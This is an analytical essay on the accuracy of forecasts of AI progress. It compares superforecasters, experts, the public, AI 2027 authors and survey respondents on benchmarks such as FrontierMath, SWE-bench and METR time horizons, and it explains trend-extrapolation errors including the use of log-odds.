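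The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than ChatGPT did. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year in which the chance of machines that could do every task would reach 50%, and the other half gave the chance for certain fixed years. The first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every occupation, instead of every task, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most respondents can't have had a settled view. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that the published dates also depend on how the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. These surveys show that researchers expected human-level AI to be decades away and were far from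 sure, but a headline year such as 2047 is much less precise than it looks.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

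Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
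| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. The scores look similar because the Brier score barely distinguishes between very low probabilities when the event happens. But the experts considered gold 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, a substantial difference to anyone deciding how much to prepare for it.

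The same people who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them more accurate than experts on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

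Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so these results don't prove that extending a trend line is the best way to forecast AI.

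The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy in the tournament and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped accuracy would show whose views on long-term dangers to trust, but neither people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe nor people who think the danger is tiny can point to a better record. With 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, a weak link could easily have gone unnoticed. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

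### Forecasts for 2025

The survey in which 421 people predicted FrontierMath scores almost exactly came from AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Besides FrontierMath and the hacking benchmark Cybench, they forecast these figures for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reports:

| | Value when they answered | Median forecast | Result |
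|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

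A score of 0 on RE-Bench matches the code a model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. The near-perfect RE-Bench forecast involved some luck, because the final figure comes from a model tested on only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have beaten it. The OSWorld comparison is also rough, because OSWorld's developers changed most of the tasks in July.

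The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, partly because the survey's $4.7 billion baseline used an August figure for OpenAI. The correct baseline for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Although respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

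Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. A person can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that high scores mean human-level AI is near, so an accurate benchmark forecast isn't much evidence for either view.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, contains some of the most aggressive public forecasts. Its scenario describes AI taking over programming and then AI research, and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later, so the scenario's accuracy is an imperfect test of their beliefs.

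Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, graded the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the pace the scenario predicted, so 50% means that progress took twice as long as predicted. Their overall figure was about 65%, which they later raised to about 75% using data up to July 2026. A development that the scenario places two years after publication would take about 37 months at 65%, or 32 months at 75%.

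The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. A leading company was supposed to be worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions can make choices that favor themselves. In the first grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the lower average pace of 65%, rather than the 75% that results from counting every prediction equally. For time horizons, they report that progress matched their model's central path (104%) but fell well short of the path on the graph they published (66%), because that graph contained an error. The published graph is the fairer one to score because it's the one readers saw.

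*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is uncertain. It wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and the low end would imply only about 1.2 times from AI. Still, Lifland and his colleagues, whose scenario had run ahead of actual progress on most measures, were now surprised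 by how quickly AI was improving.

### Which groups came closest

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Much of Todd's evidence comes from LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. He joined it in August 2025 and predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average in every group, but the best model reached 53% a year before his deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion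 in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast annualised revenue of only $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd's ranking is not enough to decide whose forecasts to trust next. All of these forecasts cover one period of fast progress, in which anyone who habitually expects a lot from AI would have done well, even without good judgement. The order also changes with the question. Superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial of novice biologists, where models helped much less than most people expected. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

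The evidence from Jacob Steinhardt's contests is mixed too. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the forecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt and users of Metaculus, a forecasting website that gives more weight to people with good records, were the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that AI experts generally underestimated progress more than the forecasters did. Steinhardt may have been an exception because he had already seen how badly the first forecasts missed.

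Metaculus users seem to forecast AI less well than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, which compared their forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before. The forecasts also beat the formula on AI, but by about 30% less than on questions in general, possibly because the AI questions were harder.

Forecasters have also misjudged how soon AI would match them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, from October 2025, contrasts two predictions from a podcast. The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one to two. By July 2026, the best systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, according to its *AI models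 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

A separate contest supports the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still finished above every individual AI system, so Cowen's prediction could be considered still open if "top human forecasters" means the very best individuals. On the more natural reading, Cowen was right and Silver was wrong by about nine years.

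### Expecting the old trend to return

One cause of the underestimates was the belief that progress would slow to its earlier rate. LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon show this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

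There were 255 days left in the year. If d is the number of days the horizon takes to double, the experts' forecast implies that

1.5 × 2^(255/d) = 3.4,

which gives a doubling time of about 216 days, or seven months. That is roughly METR's average for 2019 to 2025. Among models released after 2023, the 50% horizon had been doubling every 129 days. If the 80% horizon had kept growing at that faster rate, it would have reached 5.9 hours by the end of the year. Todd's forecast was six.

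On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the panel had expected in 2026 had already happened. By November the 50% horizon was about a working week. If the ratio between the two horizons was the same as for GPT-5, the 80% horizon was then about seven hours, twice the median expert's prediction for the end of December.

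In early 2025 it was reasonable to expect a slowdown. Todd says it was unclear then whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking AI defences, argued for caution by comparing AI progress to the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in its first seven years, and people landed on the Moon within another four years. Someone who extended that trend would have expected bases on other planets. Instead, the budget share halved, and nobody returned to the Moon for half a century. Carlini also noted that GPT-4.5 was much more expensive than GPT-4 but only slightly better on most benchmarks.

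By April 2026 there was much less reason to expect the old rate. The faster trend had lasted about two years and had held across several new models from different companies. That month, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the *AI 2027* team's timelines, partly because new models kept to the fast trend. Todd says he had corrected his forecasts by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

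Extending a simple trend line wouldn't have predicted everything, though. AI company revenue in 2025 grew faster than the two- to threefold rate that respondents were extending, so they would have had to predict an acceleration. Using a trend line also doesn't remove the need for judgement, because forecasters have to choose between a long, slow trend and a short, fast one.

### Straight lines through percentages

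The other cause is the mistake Todd made with FrontierMath, which was to treat every extra percentage point as the same amount of progress. A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, and it usually rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

A common way to straighten this curve is to use log-odds. If p is the share of problems a model solves, its log-odds are

L = ln(p/(1 − p)).

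The log-odds, L, are 0 when the model solves half the problems, negative below that and positive above. This scale makes sense if the odds of solving a problem depend on the gap between the model's ability, a, and the problem's difficulty, d. If all the problems are equally hard, the simplest version is L = a − d. When ability grows steadily, so do the log-odds, even though growth in the percentage solved speeds up and then slows down.

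FrontierMath scores look like this on the two scales:

| Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | −3.89 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | −0.41 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.75 |

The score rose by 38 percentage points and then by 54. The two increases were nearly the same size in log-odds, at about 3.5 and 3.2.

Suppose that at the end of 2025 somebody had predicted the third score from the first two alone. The score had risen by 38 points in 14 months, or about 2.7 points a month, so a straight line through the percentages gives 64% for September 2026. The log-odds had risen by about 0.25 a month, so a straight line through them gives 1.83, or a score of 86%. The actual score was 94%, which is 30 points above the first prediction and 8 points above the second.

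This example shows how large the arithmetical mistake can be, but it is weak evidence about whether log-odds predict AI progress. Anyone who already knows three scores can try several scales and keep the one that puts them nearly in a line. The fit also depends on which dates are chosen. o3 scored about 24% between the first two rows, a jump of 2.7 in log-odds in six weeks. Someone who extended that trend would have expected 94% by late February 2025, about 19 months too early. The log-odds rose by only about 0.75 over the rest of 2025.

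The person who reviewed the survey for Epoch AI made a milder version of this mistake. He had expected the FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025, and later thought he had read too much into o3's jump.

Some AI Digest respondents argued that scores rise fast once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve. Their group's median forecast was that the score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 71.7% to 88%, but it reached only 80.9%. In log-odds, the actual rise was 0.51, about half the forecast rise of 1.06. One possible reason is that some problems are faulty or unusually hard, so scores level off below 100%. In Epoch AI's pooled results, 13% of the problems had not been solved by any of the many models it had run. A forecaster who uses log-odds has to guess where this ceiling is, and a wrong guess matters most when scores are high.

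A fair test of the method would require fixing the scale, starting date and ceiling in advance, then applying the same rule to every benchmark, including those where progress later stalls.

### How wide a forecast should be

About a third of the AI Digest respondents gave each answer with a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. The ranges show how much a different result would surprise them, which a median forecast alone doesn't.

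On the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the actual result. The share was about 87% for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 76% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. For revenue it was only 58%, so many respondents had been much too sure. The benchmark figure is encouraging, but it's less solid than it might seem, because all 684 ranges depend on just five results. One more result as surprising as Cybench's would have lowered it noticeably. The people who chose to give ranges may also have been more careful forecasters than those who didn't.

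Carlini (2025) argued in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that most people's predictions about AI should have much wider ranges. That March, he said he wouldn't be surprised if models surpassed human experts at most economically valuable intellectual work within three to five years, or if models in five years were better only in ordinary ways. He thought something in between was more likely than either.

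His main evidence was his own record. Between about 2018 and 2021, he considered language models fun toys with no practical use. He thought a model trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and he kept his general view even after GPT-3. "I was wrong. I have changed my mind," he wrote.

A range as wide as Carlini's is honest, but it's hard to prove wrong because almost anything that happens by 2030 will fall inside it. It's also hard to use, because a company deciding whether to pay for safeguards next year needs to know which part of the range is more likely.

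He also asked anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it in advance and to admit the mistake if a model crosses it. He suggested some limits himself, including that language models can't produce new knowledge. He called this perhaps the last barrier he could think of that models might never cross, though he warned that "new" is hard to define. Nineteen months later, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated solutions to open problems in mathematics.
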